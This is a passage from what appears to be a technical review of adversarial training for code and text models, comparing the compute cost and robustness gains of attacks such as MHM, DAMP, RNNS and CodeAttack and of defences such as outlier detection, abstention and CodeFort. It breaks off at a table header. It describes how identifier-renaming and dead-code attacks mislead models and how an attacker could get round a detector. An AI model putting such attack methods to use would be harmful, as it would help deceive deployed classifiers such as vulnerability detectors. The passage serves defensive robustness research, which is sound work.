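The clearest comparison of old and new examples comes from work on English text. In *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (2021), Ivgi and Berant replaced words with synonyms to mislead BERT, a language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. They used an existing search attack, TextFooler, and their own best-first search, which can return to an earlier version of the text when a series of replacements stops helping. Each attack could make up to 1,000 queries per review.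 The table gives training time relative to ordinary training, and robust accuracy, which is the share of test reviews that the model classified correctly despite both attacks.

| Training | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.2% | 1× |
| Eight random versions of each review, no attack | 60.9% | 8.0× |
| TextFooler, once before retraining | 49.0% | 56.1× |
| TextFooler, at every step | 67.4% | 58.0× |
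| Best-first search, once before retraining | 54.3% | 60.0× |
| Best-first search, at every step | 78.9% | 270.7× |

Attacking at every step raised robust accuracy by 18 points with TextFooler and 25 with best-first search. With TextFooler, this took hardly longer than attacking once, although the paper doesn't explain why. Training on eight random versions of each review worked better than either one-time attack and took about a seventh of the time. A developer who has enough compute for only one round of searching may therefore get better results by training on more random changes instead.

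New examples help more on some tasks than on others. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, attacking at every step with best-first search raised robust accuracy from 62.3% to 68.7%, but took more than three times as long as attacking once. The gain was less than one percentage point on single sentences from film reviews, which offered far fewer possible replacements.

*XOXO* (2025) shows that a single round of attacks may do little to protect code models. The researchers attacked every program in a vulnerability-detection training set once, with a search called GCGS, then fine-tuned CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5+ on the original and altered programs. When they attacked the fine-tuned models again, the success rate fell by at most 10.34 percentage points, on CodeT5+. The attack on that model also became 2.51 times less efficient. Stale examples are a likely reason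 for the small gain, but the experiment didn't compare a single round with repeated attacks, so other reasons are possible.

Adversarial training doesn't need new examples in every epoch. Jia and colleagues compared their staggered schedule with attacks in every batch, starting from the same pre-trained encoder. On summarising Python code, F1 under attack was 40.70 with the staggered schedule and 32.65 with attacks in every batch, while F1 on unaltered programs was 42.12 and 32.97. On summarising Java code, F1 under attack was 38.80 with the staggered schedule and 36.10 with attacks in every batch. On code completion and clone detection, the two schedules differed by at most 0.25 points under attack. The staggered schedule also includes a full pass over the original programs in every epoch, which may account for some of the gain.

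They suggest that constant attacks make the model lose useful knowledge from pre-training. On code summarisation, the encoder's weights ended up 323 units from their pre-trained values with attacks in every batch, 233 with the staggered schedule and 208 with ordinary training. If this pattern is general, frequent attacks also make old adversarial examples become outdated faster, because the model changes more.

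### Searching a whole training set

The clone-detection dataset used by Du and colleagues has 90,102 training examples, each a pair of programs. On CodeBERT, MHM averaged 5.69 minutes per example and WIR-Random 0.63 minutes. Attacking the training set once, one example after another, would take

$$90{,}102 \times 5.69 \text{ minutes} \approx 356 \text{ days}$$

with MHM and 39 days with WIR-Random. The table extends this to ten epochs of training under each schedule.

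| Schedule | Attacks per program | MHM | WIR-Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 10 | 3,560 days | 394 days |
| Once per epoch | 10 | 3,560 days | 394 days |
| Once before retraining | 1 | 356 days | 39 days |
| Final fine-tuning, 10% of programs | 0.1 | 36 days | 4 days |

These estimates assume the attack stays as fast as it was on the original model. If the model became so robust that every MHM search ran to its limit of 3,000 queries, one pass would take about 567 days at the same speed per query. Searching is much more practical on a smaller dataset. The Java vulnerability-detection benchmark in the same study has 13,041 training programs, and MHM averaged 1.75 minutes on each, so one pass would take 16 days.

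One MHM pass over the clone-detection data takes 356 machine-days, or about 3.6 days on 100 machines. To finish in one day, the developer would need 356 machines for MHM or about 40 for WIR-Random.

The training schedule determines how many machines can run attacks at the same time. If the developer refreshes all the examples at once, every program can have its own machine, because the attacks all use the same weights. If the developer attacks at every step, only the programs in the current batch can be attacked in parallel. With batches of 32 and one machine per program, the developer could use only 32 machines, and an epoch would take at least 11 days with MHM. It would actually take longer, because each batch has to wait for its slowest search. The developer could also split the candidates within each MHM iteration between machines, but the iterations have to run in order.

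Better software could reduce the computation as well as the waiting time. In the study by Du and colleagues, MHM made only 5.5 queries a second on this task. At 1,000 queries a second, a full pass of about 170 million queries would take 47 hours, and ten refreshes would take almost 20 days. Reaching that speed would require grouping queries from many programs into large batches on a GPU, and renaming identifiers and checking the programs equally fast.

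### Preparing program sketches before training

Ramakrishnan and colleagues developed a way to train against several kinds of transformation without a long search. Their attacker, called a $k$-adversary, applies a sequence of $k$ transformations to a program. They used eight transformations:

- rename a local variable, a parameter or a field (three separate transformations)
- add a statement that never runs
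- add a print statement
- wrap the program in an error handler
- replace "true" or "false" with an equivalent expression
- unroll a "while" loop by one step

All except the last need a name or a string, which the attacker has to choose. The attacker therefore tries every sequence of transformations and uses a gradient only to fill the holes in the resulting sketches. Adding a statement that never runs, for example, gives a sketch like this:

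```java
boolean isEmpty(Buffer buffer) {
    if (false) { int HOLE = 0; }
    return buffer.offset == 0;
}
```

The complete attack on one program has three steps:

1. Apply a sequence of $k$ transformations, leaving a hole for each name or string.
2. Put a temporary token in each hole and replace it as DAMP would, using a single gradient. Different holes must get different tokens.
3. Run the model on the completed program, and keep the program if its loss is the highest so far. Repeat for every other sequence.

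A set $T$ of transformations gives $|T|^k$ sequences of length $k$. With eight transformations, there are 8 sequences for $k = 1$, 64 for $k = 2$ and 32,768 for $k = 5$. Filling the holes adds at most one gradient computation per sequence, so long sequences require too much computation because there are so many of them.

Running this attack inside the training loop would also require every training step to call an external program-analysis tool to transform the programs. Ramakrishnan and colleagues avoid this by generating all the sketches before training. A sketch doesn't depend on the model's weights, so it stays usable as the weights change. Only the tokens in its holes need updating, and the developer can replace them without transforming the program again.

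They saved computation in four other ways:

- They trained with $k = 1$, so each program needed only eight sketches. The resulting models also resisted sequences of five transformations better than normally trained models did.
- They refilled the holes after every epoch for seq2seq, a network that reads a program as a sequence of tokens, and after every two epochs for code2seq.
- They chose one transformation for the whole batch, the one with the highest total loss, instead of the worst transformation for each program.
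- They cut each training set to 150,000 programs, from original sizes of between 408,200 and 693,700.

Choosing one transformation per batch makes the attack weaker. For a batch of $b$ programs, where $L_i(t)$ is the loss on program $i$ after transformation $t$,

$$\max_{t}\; \frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} L_i(t) \;\le\; \frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} \max_{t} L_i(t)$$

If a print statement misleads the model on half the programs and a renamed parameter on the other half, the model trains on only one of these changes. The paper doesn't report how much time this saves. The model still has to process all eight versions of the batch to find the worst one, so the saving probably comes from simpler data handling.

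The model also trains on the original programs to keep its accuracy on ordinary code. The combined loss weights these programs at 0.4 and the adversarial programs at 0.6.

Even with these savings, the method needs much more computation than ordinary training. For seq2seq, each program takes 35 forward equivalents per epoch: 3 for training on the original, 21 for filling the seven sketches that have holes, 8 for comparing the versions and 3 for training on the chosen one. This is almost 12 times the computation of ordinary training. Refilling the sketches every two epochs, the schedule used for code2seq, lowers it to about 8 times.

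### How long a refresh takes

Ramakrishnan and colleagues attacked code2seq with 200,000 sketches, each combining five transformations. Transforming the programs took 10 minutes and filling the holes took 120, or about 3 and 36 milliseconds per sketch. The simpler sketches used in training may take less time to generate, but filling them should take about as long, because one backward pass gives the gradients for all the holes in a program.

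At this speed, filling eight sketches for each of 150,000 programs takes

$$150{,}000 \times 8 \times 36 \text{ ms} = 43{,}200 \text{ seconds} = 12 \text{ hours}$$

per refresh. The true figure is closer to 10.5 hours, since unrolling a loop leaves no hole to fill. They trained code2seq for 20 epochs, so refreshing every two epochs would take about five days in total. Longer sequences would soon make training impossible:

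| Sequence length $k$ | Sketches per program | Sketches for 150,000 programs | Time to fill them once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.2 million | 12 hours |
| 2 | 64 | 9.6 million | 4 days |
| 3 | 512 | 76.8 million | 32 days |
| 5 | 32,768 | 4.9 billion | 5.6 years |

A developer doesn't have to try every sequence, however. In a test of an adversarially trained seq2seq model on Java code, trying ten random sequences of five transformations on each program lowered F1 from 37.8 to 29.7, and trying 50 lowered it to 27.4. The first ten sequences caused almost 80% of the drop with a fifth of the computation. In training, trying ten sequences per program would take about 15 hours per refresh, not much more than the eight sketches for $k = 1$.

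The number of programs matters just as much. They took their sample from a Java dataset of 500,300 programs, and filling the sketches for all of them would take about 40 hours per refresh. This might be practical for one model, but they trained two architectures on four datasets and compared several training methods. They report that using smaller samples had minimal effect on the models' performance. For a dataset of 16 million programs, each refresh would take about 53 days.

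The paper doesn't specify which hardware produced these timings, but it lists the GeForce RTX 2080 Ti and Tesla V100 as the GPUs for its experiments in general. If the hole-filling used four V100s, as the largest evaluations did, a 12-hour refresh takes 48 GPU-hours. A newer GPU would be faster, so the estimates are most useful for comparing dataset sizes and sequence lengths.

The timings also suggest that generating the sketches once in advance saves little time over regenerating them before each refresh. Generating 1.2 million sketches at 3 milliseconds each takes one hour, while filling them takes 12. Over ten refreshes, regenerating them would add only nine hours to about five days of attacks. The saving is probably much larger compared with calling the analysis tool at every training step, because the GPU would have to wait each time.

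Transformation tools remain a limitation in more recent work. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of code models, describes a "pressing demand" for transformation engines that are scalable, diverse and provably correct. The survey mainly discusses teaching models to recognise disguised malicious code, but this kind of adversarial training also needs many correctly transformed programs.

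### When retraining takes longer than the attack

When the adversarial examples are refreshed only once and the training set is large, the attack can take far less time than the training. Vahdat Pour, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A Search-Based Testing Framework for Deep Neural Networks of Source Code Embedding*, attacked three models with ten kinds of refactoring, such as renaming variables or converting "for" loops to "while" loops. Their guided attack makes slightly altered copies of the model, for example by adding noise to its weights, and counts how many copies give a different answer from the original on each program. It keeps the programs with the highest counts, refactors some of the others again, and repeats.

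The guided attack took 30 hours for the three models, or about 10 hours each. The researchers then retrained each model on a dataset twice the original size:

| Model | Original training | Attack | Retraining | Attack as a share of attack and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 3 days | 10 hours | 4 days | 9% |
| code2vec | 4 days | 10 hours | 6 days | 6% |
| code2seq | 4 days | 10 hours | 8 days | 5% |

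A faster attack would have made little difference here. Two simpler attacks, which applied one or five random refactorings to each program, took 5 hours and would have saved only about half a working day. The schedule added much more time because it required training each model twice. For code2seq, the whole process took more than 12 days, compared with 4 for ordinary training.

The extra five hours for the guided attack appeared to be worthwhile. On refactored test programs, the models' scores rose by an average of 23.05% after retraining with the guided attack, compared with 3.11% with one random refactoring and 6.39% with five random refactorings. On unaltered programs, retraining lowered the average score by 7.63% with the guided attack and by more than 10% with each of the other two methods.

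Probably only part of the gain comes from robustness. After retraining with the guided attack, code2vec scored an F1 of 53.13 on programs altered by the same attack but only 36.14 on the unaltered programs. For code2seq, the scores were 56.24 and 41.19. A model that had learned to ignore refactoring would score about the same on both. These models may have learned to use patterns that the refactoring tool leaves in the code, which would not help against a different attack.

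The elapsed times may also understate how much computation the attack needed. The researchers altered about 1.9 million Java files for each experiment, so 10 hours averages 19 milliseconds per file. That is very fast for an attack that runs several copies of a model on each program, which suggests that many processors shared the work. The cluster had 32 nodes with four GPUs each, but the paper doesn't report how many nodes each task used. If the attack ran on all 32 nodes and the retraining on one, the attack needed more computation, at 320 node-hours compared with between 96 and 192 for the retraining.

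## How much robustness a stronger attack adds in training

Training against stronger attacks usually produces more robust models, but random changes, which take little computation, often provide a large part of the benefit. The size of that part depends on the model and on the attack researchers use to test it afterwards.

### Gradient-chosen names and random names

In 2020, Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained their two method-naming models in four ways. The first was normal training. The second, their own method, used eight sketches of each program, filled the holes in them with names chosen by gradient, and selected the most harmful one. The third did the same but filled the holes at random. The fourth, augmentation, trained on each original program and one randomly transformed copy.

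They then attacked every test program with all eight transformations and names chosen using gradients. The table gives the results on the Java part of CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions from GitHub. "Cost" is the estimated computation per program per epoch, in forward equivalents, based on the steps each method needs.

| Training | seq2seq: cost | F1, no attack | F1, attacked | code2seq: cost | F1, no attack | F1, attacked |
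|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 | 32.3 | 17.2 | 3 | 39.2 | 19.6 |
| Augmentation | 6 | 32.6 | 21.4 | 6 | 39.4 | 19.7 |
| Sketches, random names | 14 | 38.1 | 30.1 | 14 | 40.0 | 23.5 |
| Sketches, gradient names | 35 | 37.8 | 32.8 | 24.5 | 40.6 | 27.5 |

Training seq2seq with random names raised its F1 under attack by 12.9 points, which is 83% of the 15.6-point gain from gradient-chosen names. For code2seq, random names added 3.9 points and gradient-chosen names added 7.9, so random names gave about half the gain. Across all four datasets in the study, random names gave 48% to 84% of the gain from gradient-chosen names for seq2seq, and 49% to 57% for code2seq.

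The extra computation therefore adds different amounts of robustness to the two models. On seq2seq, training with random names takes 11 more forward equivalents than normal training and adds 12.9 points, while using the gradient takes another 21 and adds only 2.7. On code2seq, using the gradient takes another 10.5 and adds 4.0 points, which is about the same gain relative to computation as random names.

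Much of the gain on seq2seq comes from picking the worst of eight transformations instead of a random one. This needs no gradient and accounts for most of the 8.7-point difference between augmentation and random names. It didn't help on a second Java dataset, where seq2seq scored 27.8 under attack after training with augmentation and 27.5 after training with randomly filled sketches.

Some of seq2seq's improvement under attack comes from its higher F1 on unaltered programs, which rose by more than 5 points with both kinds of sketch. The drop in F1 caused by the attack is therefore a better measure of robustness. The drop was 15.1 points after normal training, 8.0 with random names and 5.0 with gradient-chosen names. By this measure, random names achieved about 70% of the benefit of gradient-chosen names, instead of 83%. For code2seq, the share is still about half.

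Code2seq gained less from adversarial training in general. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suspect this is because it represents a program as a sample of paths through the syntax tree, and one transformation can alter several paths at once.

### Stronger and weaker test attacks

The same group also attacked these models, which had trained only on single transformations, with ten random sequences of five transformations per program and gradient-chosen names. On the same Java data, F1 under this attack was:

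| Training | seq2seq | code2seq |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9.8 | 12.1 |
| Augmentation | 15.6 | 11.8 |
| Sketches, random names | 25.1 | 17.6 |
| Sketches, gradient names | 29.7 | 22.0 |

Training on one transformation clearly helps against attacks that use five. The gradient's lead over random names is also larger than in the first test, up from 2.7 to 4.6 points on seq2seq and from 4.0 to 4.4 on code2seq.

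The lead from training with gradient-chosen names almost disappears when the test attack uses a single transformation with random names. Seq2seq scored 34.3 after training with gradient-chosen names and 34.0 after training with random ones, and code2seq scored 30.4 and 29.6. The difference was at most 1.4 points across the eight combinations of model and dataset. A developer who expects only accidental changes, such as a colleague renaming a variable, would gain very little from training with gradient-chosen names.

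### Adversarial training compared with simpler defences

Yefet and colleagues compared adversarial training with defences that involve no attack. They defended code2vec against DAMP, their gradient attack, and measured robustness as the share of correct predictions that stayed correct under attack. The F1 scores in the table cover only methods that the original model named correctly, so the undefended model scores 100.

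| Defence | F1, no attack | Robustness to renaming | Robustness to an added unused variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 6.0% | about 22% |
| Adversarial training | 94.98 | 68.8% | 99.3% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 85.12 | 13.6% | 31.1% |
| Outlier detection | 97.92 | 74.4% | 96.7% |
| Training without variable names | 90.40 | 100% | 100% |

For adversarial training, Yefet and colleagues ran one step of DAMP on each training program and trained the model on the original and renamed versions together. They report that this made training about three times slower, which agrees with the count of 9 forward equivalents per program instead of 3. With this slowdown, adversarial training is still possible on a dataset as large as theirs, Java-large, which has more than 16 million methods, over 100 times as many as each of Ramakrishnan and colleagues' training sets.

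Adversarial fine-tuning took an already trained model and gave it one pass over adversarial versions of the training programs. This took much less computation, roughly that of two ordinary epochs, but the model lost about 15 points of F1 and gained less than 8 percentage points of robustness to renaming. Yefet and colleagues found this surprising. One possible reason is that the final pass included no original programs, so nothing in it preserved the model's accuracy on ordinary code.

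Outlier detection needs no retraining. It finds the variable whose embedding lies farthest from the average of the program's other names and literals. If the distance exceeds a threshold, it replaces that name with "UNK" before the program goes to the model. In a sorting function, "ttypes" would probably lie farther from the other names than "array". A lower threshold catches more attacks but also replaces more legitimate names, so a developer can adjust it to trade accuracy for robustness.

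The 74.4% for outlier detection is higher than the 68.8% for adversarial training, but it depends on the attacker not knowing about the defense, which adversarial training does not require. Yefet and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the model but not the detector. An attacker who knew about the detector could discard every name beyond its threshold and try the best of the rest, without computing any extra gradients.

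Training without variable names is another alternative, and it takes no longer than ordinary training. It replaces every variable with "UNK" in both training and use, so renaming can't affect the model. Adversarial training triples the computation and still leaves 31% of predictions vulnerable to renaming, but its F1 is 4.6 points higher than that of training without names. Whether that gain justifies the extra computation and remaining vulnerability depends on how much the task relies on names. Hiding names also doesn't protect against changes to a program's structure.

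Code2vec was slightly less robust to renaming with a vocabulary reduced to 50,000 or 100,000 names than with its original vocabulary, even though the smaller vocabularies left out the rarest names.

### Abstaining and pruning the input

A training attack that takes little computing may be enough if the model has fewer weaknesses to begin with. Bielik and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, tested this idea on type inference, in which a model predicts the type of an expression in a JavaScript or TypeScript program, such as number or string. Their training attack tried only 20 modifications per prediction. The modifications included renaming, replacing constants and adding code that has no effect. Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe the attack as a greedy search with few candidates.

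A prediction counted as robust if none of the 1,300 modifications tried by the test attack produced a wrong answer. Adversarial training alone raised robustness by 0.2 to 7.0 percentage points on five models, and left all of them below 60%. Bielik and Vechev attribute this to the length of the input, which is a whole program, often hundreds of lines long, so a change anywhere can affect every prediction.

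They therefore combined the attack with two other techniques. The first gives the model an extra "abstain" answer and a confidence threshold, so it makes a prediction only when it is confident enough. It doesn't have to guess the type of a parameter when the code gives no clue.

The second technique removes parts of the program that a prediction doesn't need. The type of a call to "parseInt", for instance, depends on the function's name and not on the names of its arguments. The procedure has four steps:

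1. Represent the program as a graph, with the syntax tree and extra links between uses of the same variable.
2. Use gradients to estimate how much each node matters to a prediction.
3. Find the smallest set of link types that still connects the important nodes to the place where the model predicts a type. A standard optimisation program does this in under a second.
4. Remove the other links, continue adversarial training on the smaller graphs, and repeat until they stop shrinking.

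After this, a renamed variable can affect a prediction only if a path still connects it to the relevant node. Bielik and Vechev then write the predicted types into the programs and train another model on the cases where the first one abstained. They repeat this until a new model adds no predictions. A final model that can't abstain handles the remaining cases.

The table shows the results for two graph networks, GGNN and GNT:

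| Training | GGNN: accuracy | GGNN: robustness | GNT: accuracy | GNT: robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 52.1% | 89.3% | 47.4% |
| Adversarial | 86.1% | 57.9% | 88.3% | 50.0% |
| Adversarial, with abstention and pruning | 87.7% | 67.0% | 86.6% | 62.3% |

For both networks, the additional techniques improved robustness more than the attack did. The experiment doesn't show whether a stronger training attack would have improved it as much.

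Before the final model, the system's robustness was 99.98% for GNT and 99.01% for GGNN. But it abstained on about 70% of the cases, and abstaining counts as robust, so a model that never answered would score 100%. GNT answered correctly in 29.3% of cases. In nine tenths of these, the answer stayed correct under every modification, and in the other tenth, at least one modification changed it to "abstain".

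These gains take a lot of computation. The models must be trained one after another, because each needs the previous one's predictions. Bielik and Vechev estimate that ten models take ten times as long as one. GGNN needed nine, including the final one. If each of the 20 modifications takes a forward pass and the model trains only on the worst, an epoch takes the equivalent of 23 forward passes per example instead of 3. Nine models would then take roughly 70 times as much computation as ordinary training of one, assuming the same number of epochs for each. The attack accounts for a factor of about eight, and the number of models for a factor of nine.

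### Attacks the model has not trained on

All the tests so far used changes that the models had seen in training, or similar ones. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues took three CodeBERT models that Yang and colleagues had trained to resist ALERT and attacked them with RNNS, which draws its names from real code. RNNS succeeded on 12.9% of pairs in clone detection, 51.9% of programs in authorship attribution and 95.4% in vulnerability detection. MHM did almost as well on vulnerability detection, with 92.2%.

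In the RNNS paper's own tests on undefended models, the attack succeeded on 46.5%, 73.4% and 69.2% of programs in the same three tasks. The comparison is approximate because a different group trained the defended models. Still, training against ALERT evidently left the vulnerability detector very easy to fool with names chosen in other ways.

Zhang and colleagues also retrained CodeBERT on adversarial examples from RNNS. They used contrastive training, which teaches a model to represent related inputs, such as two versions of a program, in similar ways. The table shows attack success rates before and after this retraining. In the Java250 task, the model identifies the programming problem that a Java program solves.

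| Task | RNNS | MHM | ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship attribution | 73.4% → 19.8% | 64.7% → 23.6% | 35.0% → 14.3% |
| Vulnerability detection | 69.2% → 40.5% | 50.5% → 23.7% | 52.3% → 24.5% |
| Java250 | 75.1% → 19.7% | 74.0% → 6.7% | 50.5% → 42.9% |

Here the protection mostly carried over to MHM and ALERT. The exception was on Java250, where ALERT's successes fell by only 15%, compared with 74% for RNNS and 91% for MHM. On vulnerability detection, the success of MHM and ALERT fell by a larger proportion than that of RNNS. Accuracy on unaltered programs also rose at least slightly in all three tasks.

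Achieving this robustness took a lot of computation. The group attacked the entire training set with RNNS, which averaged 588 queries per program on vulnerability detection, as much computation as 196 epochs of ordinary training. They didn't train a model on randomly renamed programs for comparison, so their results don't show how much of the gain required the search.

Duan and colleagues compared several training attacks directly in September 2026. They ran each attack on one part of the test set, added the resulting examples to the training data and fine-tuned the models. They then ran all the attacks on the other part of the test set and kept the examples that had succeeded. A fine-tuned model's score is its accuracy on these examples.

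On vulnerability detection, the stored examples from their own attack, STRIKE, gave these averages over CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5:

| Attack used for fine-tuning | Accuracy on STRIKE's examples |
|---|---|
| STRIKE | 68.62% |
| CODA | 55.36% |
| ALERT | 50.84% |

The models trained on CODA and ALERT did little better than chance on these examples, because the task has only two possible answers and random guessing would be right about half the time. The 50.84% looks like a large gain from training on a different attack only when compared with the original models, which would score 0% because every stored example had misled the model it was made for.

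Scores on clone detection were higher, averaging 75.06% on STRIKE's examples for models trained on BeamAttack and 77.69% for those trained on ITGen, another renaming attack. These scores are well above chance, but part of the improvement may come simply from changing the weights, since an adversarial example made for one model often fails on another. The comparison doesn't include a model fine-tuned again on unaltered programs alone, which would show how large this effect is.

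The choice of training attack hardly mattered for code summarisation. On ALERT's stored examples, average BLEU was 13.64 after training on STRIKE, 13.56 after training on BeamAttack and 12.93 after training on ALERT. On BeamAttack's examples, models trained on ALERT did slightly better than models trained on BeamAttack.

### Why the training attack is too easy a test

Let $R_A$ be the share of programs on which a model stays correct under attack $A$, and let $R^{*}$ be the share on which it stays correct under every permitted change. An attack can miss a harmful change but can't make a harmless one harmful, so

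$$R^{*} \le \min_A R_A$$

for any collection of attacks. Each attack therefore gives an upper limit on true robustness. Adversarial training with attack $A$ is designed to raise $R_A$, and may raise $R^{*}$ by much less.

On Java250, retraining CodeBERT with the RNNS attack raised its robustness to that attack from 24.9% to 80.3%, a gain of about 55 percentage points. But ALERT still succeeded on 42.9% of programs after retraining, so the model's true robustness was at most 57.1%. This upper limit is about 32 points above the 24.9% measured before retraining.

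There are at least two ways a model can learn to resist one attack without becoming generally robust. One is by learning to recognise patterns specific to that attack. For example, Ramakrishnan and colleagues' dead code always has the same form and appears at the beginning or end of a function. A model could learn to ignore this pattern and still fail if someone adds an unused calculation in the middle.

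Training can also make the gradient less informative without making the names less harmful, which researchers call gradient masking. The attack then chooses poor replacement names, and the model looks robust even though more harmful ones exist. Before adversarial training, gradient-chosen names lowered seq2seq's F1 on CodeSearchNet Java by 6.3 points more than random names did. After training, the difference was 1.5 points. This drop could mean that the model became more robust or that its gradients became less useful to the attack, and we can't tell which from these two figures alone.

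Training against a search attack such as MHM could add robustness, because MHM directly measures how each name affects the model's output. Training against a gradient attack may not be enough, since it gave Springer and colleagues' code2seq model little protection against STRATA, which uses no gradients.

Reusing stored adversarial examples makes the test even easier to pass. Duan and colleagues generated theirs against the original models, but a real attacker would look for new weaknesses in the fine-tuned ones. Zhang and colleagues ran new attacks on their retrained models, which is a more demanding test of robustness.

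### Comparing attacks at equal cost

None of these experiments used the same amount of computation for every training method. Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained a seq2seq model for ten epochs with each method, which took about 350 forward equivalents per program with gradient-chosen names and 140 with random ones. The 2.7-point lead of gradient-chosen names therefore came with two and a half times the computation.

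A developer with a budget of 350 could use random names in several other ways:

- train for 25 epochs instead of ten
- try 29 random versions of each program per epoch instead of eight
- train on 375,000 programs instead of 150,000, which is possible because the full Java dataset has 454,300

Any of these might close the gap, or might add almost nothing if the model has already learned all it can from random changes. The budget would even cover one round of a search attack. Ten epochs of normal training take 30 forward equivalents, attacking the example function once with WIR-Random takes at most 248, and ten more epochs on the original and altered programs take 60, for a total of at most 338. This would directly test whether one thorough search adds more robustness than ten rounds of gradient-chosen names.

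A fair comparison would also include the time spent transforming programs, generating candidate names and tuning each method's settings. It would need several budgets, since random changes may be the better choice when computation is scarce and gradients when it is plentiful. It would also need repeated runs. When Bielik and Vechev repeated adversarial training three times, robustness varied with a standard deviation of 0.5 to 3.1 percentage points, depending on the model. Gradient-chosen names beat random ones under gradient attack on all eight of Ramakrishnan and colleagues' combinations, so the direction of that result is fairly secure, but the size of a 2.7-point difference is less certain.

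Finally, researchers would have to run the same new attacks against every model's final weights, including at least one attack that none of the training methods used. Each attack should continue until further effort finds few more failures, because a weak test could make the training method that uses the least compute look as good as the one that uses the most.

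## Robustness training for code models with billions of parameters

CodeBERT, which many of these experiments used, has 125 million parameters, while models that write code often have billions. In *CodeFort*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained three code generators, the largest with 6 billion parameters, to resist changes to their input. They left out adversarial training because they judged that it would take too much computation.

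Their estimate uses CodeAttack, a search attack that needs at least $n$ forward passes for an input of $n$ tokens, and up to $n \times l$ if each token has $l$ substitutes. An input of 4,096 tokens, a common limit for code generators, therefore needs at least 4,096 passes. An ordinary training step on the same input is equivalent to 3 forward passes, so the attack takes roughly 1,400 times as much computation. If fine-tuning took one day, attacking every input once on the same machines would take at least 3.7 years.

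A larger model doesn't change the ratio of attack compute to training compute, because each pass takes more compute in both. Longer inputs increase the ratio, because CodeAttack needs at least one pass per token.

### Testing the estimate

The attack that Jha and Reddy (2023), in *CodeAttack*, describe has three steps:

1. Mask one token at a time, run the model, and record how much the score of the correct output falls. This takes $n$ passes.
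2. Start with the most influential token and have CodeBERT suggest 50 substitutes. Discard those of the wrong type, such as a keyword in place of a name.
3. Try the substitutes until the output becomes bad enough. If none works, keep one and go on to the next token, up to a limit of 40% of the tokens.

Jha and Reddy measured far fewer queries than estimated. CodeAttack averaged 21 to 37 queries per program on code translation and repair, and 183 to 315 on summarisation. The lower figures probably leave out the first step, since few functions are only 20 or 30 tokens long. In *Vulnerable Code Search*, however, an adapted CodeAttack made about 10,800 calls per program, enough to test 50 substitutes for each of 216 tokens. The estimate is therefore reasonable for CodeAttack.

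But CodeAttack is a poor choice for adversarial training. It can add or remove a bracket or an arithmetic symbol, which may change what the program does. Other attacks also take less computation. The table compares them on an input of 4,096 tokens with about 131 identifiers, assuming the same frequency as in the example function, which has 8 identifiers in about 250 tokens. The renaming search tests up to 30 names for each identifier, as WIR-Random does.

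| Attack | Forward equivalents | Multiple of a training step | Multiple when attacking 25% of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack, longest search | about 86,000 | 28,700 | 7,200 |
| CodeAttack, shortest search | 4,096 | 1,365 | 341 |
| Renaming search, longest | 4,061 | 1,354 | 338 |
| Renaming search, shortest | 132 | 44 | 11 |
| One gradient and one check | 4 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

Attacking only identifiers saves a lot of computation if the search succeeds early, but a failed search takes almost as much as CodeAttack's minimum. Attacking only a sample of the inputs isn't enough either, because a developer could attack at most one input in 1,365 while keeping CodeAttack's computation below that of the training itself.

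Adversarial training with a gradient attack is practical, since computing one gradient and running one check on a quarter of the inputs would add about a third to the training computation. Zhang and colleagues cite two gradient attacks on code but estimate the computation only for CodeAttack, so their argument rules out long searches but not adversarial training in general.

Fine-tuning the 6-billion-weight model took 5,000 steps with 256 inputs each, and a quarter of the inputs, or about 320,000, were altered. The gradient attack in *Vulnerable Code Search* used five gradients per program and took 4.3 seconds per program on a model with 1.5 billion weights. At that speed, attacking 320,000 programs would take roughly 16 days on one GPU, or about three days with one gradient each. A larger model and longer inputs would take several times longer, but the work could be split across many GPUs.

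Code generators present a difficulty that classifiers don't, because they learn to predict every token from the tokens before it. A variable's name is therefore part of both the input and the correct output, but the gradient with respect to the embedding estimates only the effect of changing the input. An attack that checks its choices by total loss may also favour strange names simply because they are hard to predict, even if they don't make the rest of the program harder to predict.

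### What CodeFort does instead

CodeFort trains models on random changes, which can be made without running an attack. The changes come from ReCode, a 2023 benchmark for the robustness of code generators, and fall into four groups: rewording a function's description, changing the function's name, changing the code's syntax (for example by renaming a variable or inserting dead code), and changing the code's layout. CodeFort applies up to two changes to a quarter of the training examples.

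The right response depends on the kind of change. If someone replaces a word in the description with a synonym, the correct code stays the same. If someone renames the variable "i" to "b" in the first half of a function, the model has to use "b" in the second half. CodeFort deals with this through four additions to ordinary fine-tuning:

- **Masked loss.** A model that trains on inserted dead code or typos may learn to write them. CodeFort leaves these tokens out of the loss, so the model reads them but doesn't learn to produce them. It keeps renamed variables in the loss, because the model does have to write the new name.
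- **Batch augmentation.** CodeFort adds the altered example to the batch alongside the original instead of replacing it.
- **Logit pairing.** At every token that both versions share, CodeFort compares the model's predictions for the original and the altered text, and penalises the difference.
- **Name dropout.** CodeFort hides 10% of variable and function names from the model's attention, and penalises any change in its predictions.

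The penalty for logit pairing is

$$L_{\text{pair}} = \sum_{i} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid \text{altered text before token } i)\;\big\|\;p(\cdot \mid \text{original text before token } i)\big)$$

where $i$ runs over the shared tokens, $p$ is the model's distribution over the next token, and $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical.

Adding an altered copy for a quarter of the examples raises the computation from 3 to 3.75 forward equivalents per example. If name dropout needs a separate forward and backward pass for each version in a pair, the total is 5.25, less than twice that of ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues report that the altered quarter of the data needs twice as much memory as in plain data augmentation, because the model processes both versions together.

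The test set has 1,138 Python problems. A model gets credit for a problem only if its code passes the tests on all ten altered versions. The table gives the average score over the four groups of changes. "Data augmentation" means replacing a quarter of the training examples with altered ones, without CodeFort's additions.

| Model | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | Data augmentation | CodeFort |
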